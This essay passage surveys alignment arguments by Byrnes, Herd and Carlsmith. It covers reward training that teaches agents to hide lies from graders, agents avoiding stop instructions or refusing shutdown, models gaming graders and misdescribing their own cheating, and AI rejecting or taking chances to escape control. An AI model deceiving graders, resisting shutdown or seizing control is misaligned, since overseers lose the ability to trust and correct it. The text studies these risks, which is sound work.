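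The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, though, and an AI needn't begin with a comparable desire. The selective liar's advantage may also be too small for training to find, since one missed lie in 1,000 tasks adds only 0.001 points per task. An honest agent might keep its good habit because the cases that would change it are rare, just as the two-cue robot could keep a bad one. Byrnes answers that the change can happen in small steps, from an AI leaving out something barely worth mentioning to actively covering its tracks. He accepts that his argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning doesn't always find the highest-scoring policy.

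Another objection, from Paul Christiano, is that the grader could become more capable along with the agent. Byrnes agrees that this could limit how far an agent drifts, but he doesn't expect any grader to catch everything.

He would rather look for rewards that also depend on what happens inside the agent. He thinks human social instincts work somewhat like this, responding to some of a person's own thoughts. That would help explain why people can feel guilty about a plan nobody else knows about. An AI version might penalize the intention to deceive, whether or not the lie succeeded.

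Nobody has shown how to build a reward like this for a capable AI, and Byrnes says his essay doesn't explain in detail how to avoid the problem. The reward would need a detector for deceptive intentions, which would also make mistakes. If the detector missed 5 of the 100 lies, an agent could learn to think in the ways the detector missed, and the arithmetic would be the same as before. This concern is realistic because Anthropic's tool for describing a model's internal activity sometimes invents details.

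The best reply to Byrnes's argument, as applied to today's language models, is that they learned most of their habits from human text, which is full of people who keep promises when nobody is watching. Byrnes largely accepts this. His argument is mainly about future agents that learn the way he thinks the brain does, and he applies it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

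The urgency of Byrnes's argument therefore depends on how much reward training a model gets and how many lies its graders miss. A grader that accepted Claude Fable 5.2's misleading descriptions of its own cheating would have rewarded exactly what he worries about.

### Whether obedience is the right aim

Even if these methods worked perfectly, it isn't obvious that developers should use them to make an AI follow instructions. Seth Herd's *Problems with Instruction-Following as an Alignment Target* (2025) examines this aim because he considers it the one developers are most likely to choose.

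Instructions given at different times can conflict. Suppose someone tells a capable agent to find a cure for a disease, and a month later tells it to stop. If the agent has adopted the cure as its goal, it has a reason to avoid hearing the second instruction. Its designers therefore need it to care about what its user wants now, including that it be easy to interrupt, and not just about finishing the original task. Rewarding completed tasks discourages stopping, because an agent that stops halfway usually earns nothing.

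An obedient AI is also only as good as the person in charge of it. Ranked instructions and principles that a user can't override reduce this problem. But a model that refuses some orders on principle must judge when to refuse, and it could be wrong. For instance, it might refuse a legitimate order to shut down because it believes its work is saving lives.

The main argument for obedience is that if people can interrupt and correct an AI, they don't have to specify good values perfectly before switching it on. This seems a strong reason to prefer obedience for now, provided that the AI's willingness to accept correction is more reliable than the rest of its behavior. Obedience doesn't stop a malicious person from giving the orders, so it leaves the question of who should control such systems to laws and institutions.

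In *How Human-like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, argues that an AI with strange or imperfect motives can still follow instructions safely, as long as it reliably rejects what he calls *rogue options*, such as a chance to escape human control. The o3 snapshot that returned an even number to please a grader had a poor motive, but its answer harmed nobody. On this view, developers can accept many such faults if the model would turn down any real chance to seize power.

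Several imperfect motives might each be enough to make an AI reject a rogue option, so one could fail without causing disaster. Giving an AI such motives is much easier than giving it perfect ones. It also fits what we know about reward training, which seems to produce a mixture of habits and aims more often than a single clear goal.

The difficulty is reliability. Developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see what it does, so they have to judge from tests that it may recognize as tests. Byrnes's prisoner would pass every test until the gates opened. Even a very low failure rate could matter at scale. If AI agents got 100,000 chances to seize power and rejected 99.99% of them, they would still take about 10.

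Carlsmith's position is more plausible if people also limit what an AI can do, so that it rarely has a real chance to go rogue and a single failure is survivable. How reliable the AI must be then depends partly on security and monitoring, which developers can test directly. But those limits become harder to maintain as people give AI systems more access and longer tasks, and a more capable system may find options that its developers didn't think to block.
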